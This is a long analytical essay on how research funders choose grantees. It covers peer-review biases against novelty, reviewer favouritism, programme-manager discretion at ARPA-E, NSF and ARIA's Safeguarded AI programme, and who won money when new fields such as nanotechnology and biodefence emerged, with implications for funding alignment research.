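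Even after the researchers adjusted for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's severity, the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If five reviewers with errors of that size judge each proposal, one that deserves half a point more than its rival will still score lower about a third of the time. So much of what looks like conservatism in any one decision may be random disagreement among reviewers.

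Funding agencies show a pattern similar to the medical school's. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) used all applications to a leading Swiss programme and found that scientists with novel publications were more likely than others to apply, but got lower ratings and were less likely to win funding. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway lists several studies with similar results, one of them on the council's own reviewers.

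### Reputation makes up for novelty

The European Research Council (ERC) ought to be an exception, because the EU set it up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research and it tells its panels that this is its aim. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) analysed about 8,700 applications from the ERC's first seven years. Veugelers had been a member of the ERC's governing council.

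The researchers could not see the proposals or the scores, so they looked at applicants' publications from the previous five years. They counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for citing journals that had never been cited together before, with more credit when the journals were less closely related. About 14% of applicants had written at least one such paper.

In the raw figures, these applicants succeeded about as often as everyone else. Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty for novelty when they compared people with similar career stages, fields, countries and numbers of publications, and it hardly changed when they also adjusted for citations. Citations also had a large effect. Applicants with a paper among the most-cited 1% in its field succeeded at roughly twice the average rate.

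Their model gives coefficients rather than chances, but it is easy to convert them. Suppose that an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10% chance of a grant, which is close to the ERC's overall success rate. The coefficients then imply these chances for applicants who are otherwise alike:

| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% (assumed) |
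| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly novel and highly cited | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |

Applicants with both novel and highly cited papers did better than those with neither, but worse than those with only highly cited papers. The penalty for novelty was larger early in a career. Among applicants without a highly cited paper, novelty would cut a 10% chance of success to about 6% for early-career researchers and 8% for established ones, though the drop for established researchers was not statistically significant.

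The ERC's two-step procedure may help explain how this happens. Panels of 12 to 16 scientists each screen 100 to 200 short proposals, together with the applicants' CVs. They then read full proposals from the applicants who pass, with advice from outside reviewers. Among highly cited applicants, novelty counted against people in the quick first step but made no clear difference in the second. Among other applicants, it made no clear difference in the first step but counted against them in the second. Perhaps a full proposal reassured panels about a strange idea only when they already thought well of the applicant. According to a Science|Business news report on the study, the panels were so overloaded that members looked up applicants' citation figures online as a short-cut.

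The version that came out three years later, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was worse for applicants outside top host institutions.

Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied to the study in Science|Business that unusual combinations of journals are only one aspect of novelty. Leptin added that many of the applicants concerned probably work across several fields, and that the ERC already knew its panels found such work hard to judge. The ERC has since dropped feasibility from the criteria for the first step. Leptin also pointed out that the difference does not appear among senior applicants or those at top institutions, although the study's 2022 version did find a smaller penalty for senior applicants. This is a weak defence against the charge of favouring incumbents, because it means the penalty falls on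 applicants who are neither senior nor at a top institution.

Rejection may also teach applicants to be cautious. Early-career researchers who reached the ERC's second step and failed later published less work that was highly novel than they had before, which Veugelers and colleagues tentatively interpret as a lesson learned from rejection. This makes it harder to judge reviewers by what an agency funds. Brookings (2023) cites Packalen and Bhattacharya's work on the age of ideas in funded research as one reason to doubt that NIH review finds breakthroughs. But an agency could fund mostly old ideas even if its reviewers were open to new ones, because applicants had stopped submitting them.

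### Are reviewers scoring the name?

None of these studies isolated the effect of prestige by showing reviewers the same proposal under different names. Highly cited scientists may win ERC grants because they write better proposals.

Agencies also ask reviewers to consider the applicant. Until January 2025, NIH reviewers scored the importance of the problem, the originality of the work, the soundness of the approach, the investigator's qualifications and whether the institution could support the project. Under the last criterion, the rules gave credit to well-equipped universities. Such a rule favours incumbents, but an agency can change it much more easily than it can remove reviewers' own deference to prestigious universities. Since then, NIH reviewers have still considered the investigator and the institution, but no longer give either a numerical score.

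There is some evidence that reviewers respond to more than an applicant's reputation. Two economists compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants later produced. Science News reported that grants with better scores tended to lead to more highly cited papers and more patents. A score 10 points worse, on a scale of 100, went with 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained when the economists compared applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions.

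This doesn't rule out a prestige effect, since reviewers can recognise good ideas and still give famous applicants higher scores. The data also cover only grants that the NIH funded, so they would leave out any brilliant but unfamiliar proposals that reviewers turned away. The early-career studies are more reassuring, since past awards did not raise reviewers' scores in the large replication, and a London, Oxford or Cambridge address made no clear difference in the Medical Research Council's final round.

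New teams may be at a disadvantage even when their members are well known. Veugelers and colleagues report that Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo studied applications to EPSRC and found that new and diverse teams were less likely to win funding, as were teams whose members had backgrounds in several disciplines. Much alignment research needs such teams, for example when economists work with people who train models.

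### Reviewers and their own subjects

Reviewers seem to favour applicants whose work they use. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them, and treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse favouritism with merit. Some committee members serve for four years and others attend a single meeting, and the long-serving members have more influence although they are no better qualified. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of long-serving members. Each additional long-serving member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter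 of a standard deviation in quality.

Related reviewers were also better judges. To show this, Li assessed the quality of rejected applications by matching their titles to papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards. This works because NIH reviewers expect so much preliminary evidence that many people apply with nearly finished research. That expectation must itself be a serious obstacle for anyone with a new idea. Strong applicants gained from a related reviewer who could see their quality, and Li estimated that ignoring these relationships would make the funded research 2% to 3% worse, as measured by publications and citations.

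The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worried that a student from a minority or a rural institution might be put off entering a "clubby" field, a loss that no study of applications would detect.

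Boudreau and colleagues found, by contrast, that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise, probably because specialists notice more faults. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point out of 10 lower than the most distant reviewers did. The researchers saw no sign that reviewers were sabotaging rivals, since reviewers were not especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work.

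Both findings can be true. The reviewers Li studied knew who the applicants were and argued about them in a meeting, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had applied. Li also measured closeness to a person's work, and Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness to a topic. A specialist might find more wrong with a proposal than anyone else on the panel and still speak up for it because a respected colleague wrote it.

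### The case for cautious reviewers

Caution could be the right policy if it keeps out bad work without losing too many good ideas. Panels do seem able to keep out bad work. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the NIH data and concluded that panels can distinguish the top 20% from the bottom half, as Lab Manager reported. But they also found that scores poorly predicted which of the 102,740 grants in the top 20% would be most productive.

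This suggests that reviewers are more useful for removing weak applications than for ranking strong ones. The reviewers for the Systemic AI Safety Grants cut more than 300 applications to 82, and if they were as good as NIH panels, they probably removed many weak ones. Choosing 20 from the 82 was much harder. The 82 were roughly the top quarter of applications, a range in which NIH scores barely predict which project will do best, so small preferences for a familiar name or method could have decided the result without anybody noticing.

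Misha Teplitskiy, who worked with Lane on the experiment with made-up scores, found in a separate study with other colleagues that scientific journals favoured novel papers. Lane and colleagues suggest why journals and funders might differ. Journal reviewers judge finished work, whose authors can show that the idea succeeded, and can concentrate on finding errors. Grant reviewers have to forecast whether an idea will succeed, and if they look for errors in the same way, they will find plenty in a project that has not started yet.

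Citation data offer some support for funding riskier research. Veugelers and colleagues cite earlier findings that highly novel papers have more citations on average than other papers, and are more likely to be among both the most cited and the least cited. However, these findings cover only projects that were funded, finished and published, so they may overstate how well the novel proposals that reviewers turn down would have done.

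### Too few people to ask

Alignment research cannot copy the NIH's system of standing review committees. The NIH has about 180 of them, each with 15 to 30 long-serving members who know a fairly narrow area. In a young field, most of the experts can apply to the same call for proposals, which leaves few to review it. If a field has 300 qualified researchers and 60 teams of three apply, 120 are left without a proposal of their own, and many of them will share an office, a funder or a former supervisor with an applicant.

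A funder can accept these conflicts of interest, or it can recruit reviewers from older fields such as machine learning, computer security and economics. Li's results suggest that insiders would recognise good work better but also favour people they already cite. Outsiders would have fewer friends among the applicants. At the medical school, reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, but the researchers thought they were worse at distinguishing the best proposals from the rest. Those outsiders were still medical scientists, and someone who works on databases may understand a proposal about deceptive models much less well than a cardiologist understands one about endocrine disease.

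What counts as novel also depends on who sits on the panel. A plan to train a model with a hidden goal and see whether auditors can find it may look routine to an alignment specialist and bizarre to a professor of statistics. In a general competition for computer science funding, reviewers might mark down alignment proposals as a class. In a call for alignment research alone, marking every proposal down equally would not change the ranking, and the winners will be the proposals that look least strange to the reviewers.

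The same goes for disputed proposals. Suppose the scores of 10, 10 and 9 in the earlier example came from a panel's three alignment specialists, and the 3 and the 2 from its two outsiders. Averaging would then discard the opinion of the people who knew most about the subject. But the specialists might instead have been favouring a friend, with only the outsiders reading critically. The scores would be the same in both cases, which is one reason some agencies let an official overrule them.

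### Who would gain in alignment

Prestige would help elite universities most directly, and it probably matters more in a young field, as Azoulay and colleagues' work on citations in new areas suggests. Applicants can benefit from it without any past work on alignment. Economists at Yale and MIT would benefit even though they are new to AI, while a well-funded safety non-profit would benefit only if the reviewers had heard of it.

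A novelty penalty works against anyone whose idea doesn't belong to an established discipline, including some incumbents, since several of the foundation-backed non-profits grew up around unusual research programmes. It would favour applicants whose methods reviewers already trust, such as a formal verification group that wants to extend its usual proofs to an AI system. If alignment panels behave like the ERC's, a highly cited researcher with an odd proposal could still have better odds than an unknown applicant with a conventional one.

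Reviewers loyal to their own subjects would favour whichever group the panel is drawn from. Alignment specialists would tend to support the laboratories and non-profits they already cite, and machine learning professors would tend to support other machine learning professors. A funder that picks reviewers from the fields it hopes to attract may therefore favour newcomers to alignment over the researchers who established the field.

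Averaging rewards proposals that give nobody a reason to object. That doesn't by itself favour any class of institution, but a university with an experienced grants office is good at writing such proposals. All four tendencies together may most help a respected professor from a neighbouring field who is applying for the first time with a careful and fairly ordinary project. They are worst for an independent researcher with an idea that only a few specialists admire.

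## What programme managers do with their discretion

Programme manager discretion is an agency official's freedom to choose projects without following reviewers' ranking. The official can fund a proposal that only a few specialists admire, but can also turn down one that every reviewer liked, or favour a former colleague. The effect on concentration depends on what else the official controls, because much of the selection can happen before any reviewer reads a proposal.

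### What an official may control

Whoever writes a call for proposals decides which problems are eligible for funding. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, hires programme directors who set technical targets and then ask for proposals to meet them. Its 2010 battery programme called for electric-car batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour. Applicants could propose any chemistry, but the programme did not fund work on other problems.

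Officials may also invite people to apply or discourage them from applying. ARPA-E applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Officials often choose the reviewers too, and after the reviews they may be free to fund a low-ranked proposal ahead of a high-ranked one. Some can also stop a project already running. Most public funders intervene little once they have made a grant, but *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project.

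An agency that follows panel rankings gives its officials few of these powers. It funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out. The main alternative is the ARPA model, named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. Under this model, according to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, programme directors design programmes, select projects and actively manage them. ARPA-E adopted it in 2009. Its programme directors have "wide autonomy", in the words of the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), and serve renewable three-year terms.

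An official who expects to leave in three years gains little from a record of safe choices. *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* (Gerbi 2023) adds that term limits bring in different people and ideas. But Gerbi also thinks that taking risks well requires a community that officials "honestly trust" to challenge them and share its networks. A new director has little time to build such a community, and will probably rely on people they already know.

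### What ARPA-E's directors chose

ARPA-E is a good place to study discretion because it collects outside reviews but its directors can ignore them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with reviewers' scores for 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. Three reviewers typically scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and the directors selected 31%.

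The researchers worked out which proposals would have won under a strict ranking. The battery programme, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so they drew a line under the ninth-highest average score and counted any winner below it as "promoted". Across the agency, 55% of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 were promoted. Random selection would have promoted closer to 69%, so the directors gave the scores some weight, but not much. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the directors had followed the ranking.

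Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. When the researchers considered the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no clear difference. A director who chose this way might well prefer a proposal with scores of 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2 to one with five 7s. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", but the researchers tested 15 words, so this result could be due to chance.

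Reviewers scored the team's qualifications separately, and those scores had little or no relationship with selection. Directors may have been open to unknown applicants, or they may have chosen teams they already knew and not needed a reviewer's opinion of them. Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying information from the data to protect applicants, so their study cannot show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether discretion concentrated the money.

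The promoted projects seem to have done about as well as the others. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication and about 3 points more likely to produce a patent application, but both differences could easily be due to chance. For patent applications, the data are compatible with promoted projects doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better. Projects with a low score from their harshest reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which suggests that those reviewers were sometimes right. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. The directors also managed the projects they chose, and good management may have made up for some poor choices.

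### Grants that began with a conversation

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its officials make small grants without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, counted 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million, or less than $60,000 each on average.

In 2005, 76% of applications succeeded, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. Most of the selection happened before researchers applied, because most grants followed a conversation between the researcher and an official. Researchers who had never met an official, or had been discouraged by one, would not be counted as rejected applicants.

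The officials spread their grants among many researchers. More than 3,700 led at least one, with an average of about 1.3 each, though these figures don't show how the grants were distributed across universities. The grants may also have helped researchers enter the reviewed system. About two-thirds of grant holders who answered a survey had used their results for a regular proposal or planned to, and 73% of those known to have submitted one had already won funding. Some of these researchers may have been strong enough to succeed anyway. If the first grant did help them, the officials were choosing who would benefit from cumulative advantage.

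Wagner and Alexander concluded that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results, compared with the 3% that a National Academies report had suggested was normal. One grant in the 1990s supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore. No refereed paper had yet proposed the method, which is now an established way to sequence DNA. The 10% figure is uncertain because the evaluation had no control group and found its examples partly by asking grant holders and officials.

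The officials could have spent up to 5% of the agency's budget this way, but a 2001 review found that they had spent about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency did not reward risk-taking. They also noticed that several of the successes came from established mid-career scientists who were moving into a new subject. The agency's officials can still make such grants, now for up to $300,000, according to Robohub's *Funding high-risk proposals at the National Science Foundation*.

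### When reviewers chose better

The clearest evidence against discretion comes from the NIH, whose staff often depart from reviewers' rankings when they award fellowships to young researchers. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that the rankings predicted high-quality science and later research independence better than the staff's choices did.

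One of the outcome measures favours the reviewers. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?*, an earlier summary of the work, measured success by whether people later had independent careers funded by the NIH. NIH reviewers also help decide who gets that funding, so a researcher whose ideas they dislike could be turned down twice for the same reason. This objection is weaker against the finding on scientific quality.

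An ARPA-E director also has a different job from a fellowship official. The director designs a programme, chooses projects that fit together in it, and can fund several rival approaches to the same target. Reviewers see only a few of the proposals, so they cannot judge how well the projects fit together. A fellowship official chooses individuals, and it is less clear what the official can see that a panel cannot.

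Ginther and Heggeness also warn that regression discontinuity does not suit many funding schemes, because officials who fund applications out of rank order blur the cut-off that the method depends on.

### ARPA's computing office in the 1960s

Programme managers at ARPA's computing office did use their discretion to concentrate money, and the results were some of the most important in the history of computing. This suggests that concentration is not always a failure.

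In 1962, ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at MIT, to run the office. He wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed in punched cards and came back later for the results. The office had roughly $10 million to $15 million a year in its early years, and he could spend it without a review panel's approval.

Licklider mostly funded people he knew. In November 1962, he discussed his plans with Robert Fano, an MIT professor, on a train home from a conference in Virginia. Fano wrote a proposal, and in 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2.2 million for Project MAC, a laboratory for AI and for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. John McCarthy had worked on time-sharing with Licklider before moving to Stanford, and ARPA funded his AI research there. It also funded Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute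 of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon.

Project MAC received about $3 million a year for the rest of the decade, so one laboratory took roughly 20% to 30% of the office's early budget. ARPA's AI funding was even more concentrated, with most of it going to MIT, Stanford, Carnegie and the Stanford Research Institute, a separate laboratory near Stanford.

The office's researchers developed time-sharing, much of early computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Goldstein and Kearney note that people often cite the internet to justify DARPA's budget, but a famous success is weak evidence of how the average project performs. The office also paid for ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that cost about four times the original estimate and had a quarter of the planned processors.

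Some recipients became established because ARPA funded them. Stanford and Carnegie did not set up computer science departments until 1965, after ARPA had begun to fund the two universities. The University of Utah had no great reputation in computing when David Evans, whose work ARPA had supported at Berkeley, moved there and won a large contract to study graphics. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse at the Stanford Research Institute, recalled that reviewers for another funder had turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing. A panel that relied on reputation might not have funded Utah or Engelbart.

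Researchers without a connection to the office had much less chance of funding. The National Science Foundation spread smaller sums for computing across many more campuses in the same period. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks at Cornell, depended mainly on the US Navy, while ARPA's favoured AI laboratories mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. ARPA's network of researchers left out the approach that became the basis of modern AI, although more money in the 1960s might not have brought that forward by much, because the computers of the time were so weak.

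New directors did little to change the network. Licklider left in 1964 and recommended Ivan Sutherland, who had a doctorate from MIT, as his successor. Sutherland's deputy, Robert Taylor, took over in 1966 and recruited Lawrence Roberts, also from MIT, who succeeded him. Licklider returned in 1974.

### Safeguarded AI: one director's idea

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the ARPA model, and its Safeguarded AI programme is the best test so far of how programme managers use their discretion over alignment funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project.

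The programme grew out of the ideas of its first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is safe. In a thesis published in early 2024, he proposed that people first write a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system will act, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen there. The AI would then produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before anyone used the controller. This can work even if nobody understands the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate and the specification being complete.

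ARIA has split the money very unevenly between parts of the programme. ARIA (2024) announced the theory call, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* described the call for software tools, and ARIA (2025) set out the plan for machine learning.

| Part of the programme | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m in the first call | 22 projects |
| Software tools and interfaces | £14.2m planned | 3 to 6 teams planned |
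| Machine learning | £18m planned, then cancelled | One non-profit planned |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 projects |

The theory projects are the easiest to compare with the Systemic AI Safety Grants, because ARIA's *Funded projects* names all their leaders. Universities lead 16 of the 22. The other six belong to two independent researchers, a small company (Hashberg), and three specialist organisations: Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. By first-named organisation, Oxford leads three projects, while University College London and Tallinn University of Technology lead two each. The Herfindahl index is

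H = (3² + 2² + 2² + 15 × 1²) ÷ 22² = 32 ÷ 484 = 0.066

This is slightly lower than the 0.075 for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Russell Group universities lead 11 of the 22 projects, or 50%, compared with 70% in the earlier scheme. With lists this short, the gap could easily be due to chance. Even so, two people with no institution won grants.

The theory grants look more concentrated by money than by number of projects. Oxford's three projects received over £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. If ARIA spent the £3.5 million it advertised, Oxford got at least 29% of the money for 14% of the projects. Oxford also led two of the nine teams in the programme's original applications area, according to the university's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

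The theory teams vary less in their methods than in their employers. At least nine of the 22 project titles refer to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, or to its tools. This focus was a deliberate bet on a common mathematical language for modelling many kinds of system. It gave independent category theorists a realistic chance of a grant and gave leading machine learning laboratories with no interest in the subject little reason to apply.

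### Eighteen million pounds and a change of plan

Dalrymple's largest planned grant would have concentrated the money without giving it to an established university. ARIA intended to award £18 million, or 31% of the whole budget, to a single organisation for machine learning research. According to the listing on fundsforNGOs, universities could not host the work directly and for-profit companies could not apply. But a new team could apply by founding a British non-profit, and a leading AI company could do so by setting up an affiliate. ARIA also helped potential applicants form teams by inviting expressions of interest beforehand and offering to introduce people to one another.

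ARIA never made the award. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple told two colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably select nobody, because AI companies were likely to develop most of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. ARIA had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare their proposals.

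Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, then replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to the software tools instead. She also writes that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round for the nine applications teams, although it said it might extend funding for a few that had made exceptional progress. Such extensions favour existing recipients, since nobody else can compete for them.

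The eight cybersecurity projects get an average of £2.75 million, about 17 times the average for a theory project if ARIA spent the advertised £3.5 million on theory. They use AI to prove that important software and hardware are secure. Some of this work, such as containing AI agents, could help with alignment, but much of it is ordinary computer security. The subject is close to the past work of ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme that Dalrymple cited as proof that verified software can resist attack. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were about AI progress, and they may be sufficient.

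ARIA has kept the same freedom for the next round. Its cybersecurity call is open to universities, companies and non-profits, but the agency may make no awards in a given cycle, pause the call or close it early. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 30 November 2026 as the date for notifying the latest applicants. A university, which has other income, can cope with sudden changes more easily than a small organisation founded to win one large grant.

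### Whom the official knows, and for how long

Programme managers who use their discretion to award grants draw on their own networks instead of the reviewers'. If the reviewers are mostly professors at elite universities, a programme manager from outside that circle may spread the money more widely, while one from inside it may concentrate it further, since one person knows fewer people than a panel does.

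Term limits can also spread money to more laboratories, but they do much less when officials choose their successors from among their own colleagues, as they did at ARPA's computing office. Suppose 100 laboratories could do good work in a field, and each official knows 20 of them. If one official stays for nine years, only those 20 have a connection. If three officials serve three years each and their contacts overlap only by chance, about 49 laboratories have a connection at some point. If each new official shares 15 of their 20 contacts with the previous one, the total is at most 30.

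Ammann's appointment is closer to that case, because she had worked with Dalrymple throughout. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so there may not be time for another director to bring in a different network. Open calls limit the influence of a director's network, and ARIA has used them throughout, whereas Licklider mostly approached people himself. If a new alignment programme gives its officials wide discretion, the director's previous colleagues are probably a better guide to the winners than a ranking of universities. If the director comes from the alignment field, specialist non-profits and independent researchers have a better chance than they would if a panel of computer science professors chose the winners.

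## Who received the money when earlier fields were new

A programme director's old colleagues are too few to fill a whole field, so if a government wants much more alignment research than is done now, most of it has to come from researchers who currently work on something else. This might give outsiders a chance, because nobody has a long record in a new subject, and a young researcher or a new organisation could compete with a famous laboratory on nearly equal terms. Or the usual institutions might win again, because they have the staff, equipment and grants offices to move into a subject as soon as there is money for it.

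Both could be right, since one is mostly about people and the other about their employers. A new field might attract mostly researchers who have never worked on it before, nearly all of them at the universities that already win most grants.

### The price of changing subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. The NIH usually lets researchers propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. Myers compared the scientists who applied with those who could have but didn't.

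The study needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. Myers used an algorithm that compares two texts, here a scientist's past papers and the text of the call, by the topics they share:

Sim(a, b) = sum over all topics j of wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b)

The weight wⱼ(a) rises with how often topic j comes up in text a, and it is multiplied by √(1/fⱼ), where fⱼ is how common the topic is in the literature. Both weights contain that square root, so a shared topic counts in proportion to 1/fⱼ, and a topic 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. Rare topics count more because two papers that mention the same obscure protein probably belong to the same small field, whereas papers that mention cancer may have little else in common.

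Myers assumed that scientists apply when the funding they can expect outweighs the burden of applying and retooling. Calls differed in how much money they offered and how close they were to a given scientist's work. Myers could therefore use scientists' choices between calls to estimate how much extra money would exactly offset moving to a topic further from their own.

Myers calculates that making a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to their past work requires about four times as much expected funding. Expected funding is the size of the grant times the chance of winning it, so a scientist with a one in five chance of $1 million would want the same chance of $4 million to make the change. The new project can still be related to the old one. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and all the likely next projects concern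 viruses or vaccines.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a plain summary of the research, estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by 30% would cost roughly $4 million. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides and about 15 times the £200,000 maximum for a Systemic AI Safety Grant. Yet changes of this size are common in the data, so many scientists must have their own reasons for making them.

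How closely a call matched researchers' past work also affected who applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These estimates may be too high for alignment. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and the head of one NIH institute described using them to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Scientists may have neglected some of those fields because they found them dull or unpromising. If so, part of the price reflects the subject's lack of appeal rather than its distance from their earlier work. Biomedical researchers also need expensive equipment, and single items often cost over $100,000. A mathematician who turns to alignment mainly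 needs time to read, though someone who wants to train large models needs a great deal of computing.

Targeted grants changed what the winners worked on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single grant did not keep scientists in the subject.

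This suggests that applicants to a call in a new area will mostly be people who already work on related subjects, and large universities employ more of them. If one researcher in 100 works close to a new subject, a university with 300 researchers has a 95% chance of employing at least one, and an institute with 30 has a 26% chance. Researchers at the two are equally likely to apply, but the money still ends up distributed much as it was before. Myers also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than repay the cost of attracting them. That finding does not suggest that a new subject mainly attracts people without a record.

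### Nanotechnology

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in the 2001 budget year with about $465 million, spread over several agencies. Nanotechnology deals with structures a few billionths of a metre across. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists had worked at that scale for years, so many of them could apply for the money with little change of subject.

The initiative's first large university centres went to well-known, long-established research universities. In 2001 the National Science Foundation held a competition and picked six to share about $65 million over five years: Columbia, Cornell, Harvard, Northwestern, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Rice. Rice is much smaller than most of its rivals, but researchers there discovered the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs in 1985, so it was already established in this subject, if not in science generally.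 In later rounds the foundation added less famous universities, including Ohio State, Northeastern and Arizona State.

The foundation's shared laboratories are more direct evidence of what happened to the first recipients. Since 1994 it had paid for a network of five universities (Cornell, Stanford, Penn State, Howard and the University of California, Santa Barbara) that let outside researchers use their equipment for making tiny devices. In 2004, after another competition, it replaced this with a network of 13. All five original members were in the new network, which Cornell led, but their share of the places fell from 100% to 38%. Their share of the budget could well have been higher, because the sites differed in size.

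New organisations formed inside existing ones. In 2004, for example, the University at Albany opened a college devoted to nanotechnology, built up largely with money from New York State and companies such as IBM. These lists of centre awards leave out the initiative's many smaller grants to individual researchers, where newcomers may have done better.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. NIH spending on biodefence (protection against germs used as weapons) rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by 2004. Only a few laboratories had worked on the relevant diseases before the attacks.

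In 2005 Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, and more than 700 colleagues published an open letter protesting that new grant money was pulling microbiology away from germs that make far more people ill, which NIH officials disputed. The signatories counted 33 NIH grants for research on the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and four other diseases in the years 1996 to 2000, and 497 between 2001 and January 2005. The holders of the 33 earlier grants could have won only a fraction of the 497, so most of the people who won the new grants must have been new to the subject.

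In 2003 the NIH chose established institutions to lead its eight new regional centres of excellence for biodefence, after a peer-reviewed competition. The centres were worth about $350 million over five years. Seven universities and medical schools led one each: Chicago, Duke, Harvard Medical School, Maryland at Baltimore, the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston, the University of Washington and Washington University in St Louis. The New York State Department of Health led the eighth. Duke, the University of Washington and Washington University were already among the ten largest recipients of NIH money. Galveston was not, but it had a strong group working on dangerous viruses.

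Each of the eight centres had a different lead institution, so the top three held 37.5% of the awards and the Herfindahl index was 0.125, the lowest possible for eight grants. The awards were spread this evenly largely because of the programme's design. The NIH wanted a centre in each of the government's ten health regions, and in 2005 it filled the two gaps with centres at Colorado State University and the University of California, Irvine, which lowered the top three's share to 30%. Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania, both larger recipients of NIH money than Maryland, are in the same region as Maryland, so at most one of the three could lead a centre. Each lead institution also shared its money with partner universities in its region, often including the larger recipients of NIH money.

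### When the government withheld the money

Human embryonic stem cells are a contrasting test case because the American government restricted its funding just as the field was starting. The cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. US law effectively ruled out federal funding for that work, so Thomson used money from the company Geron.

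In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them a poor basis for medical treatments. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to do that work in a physically separate laboratory.

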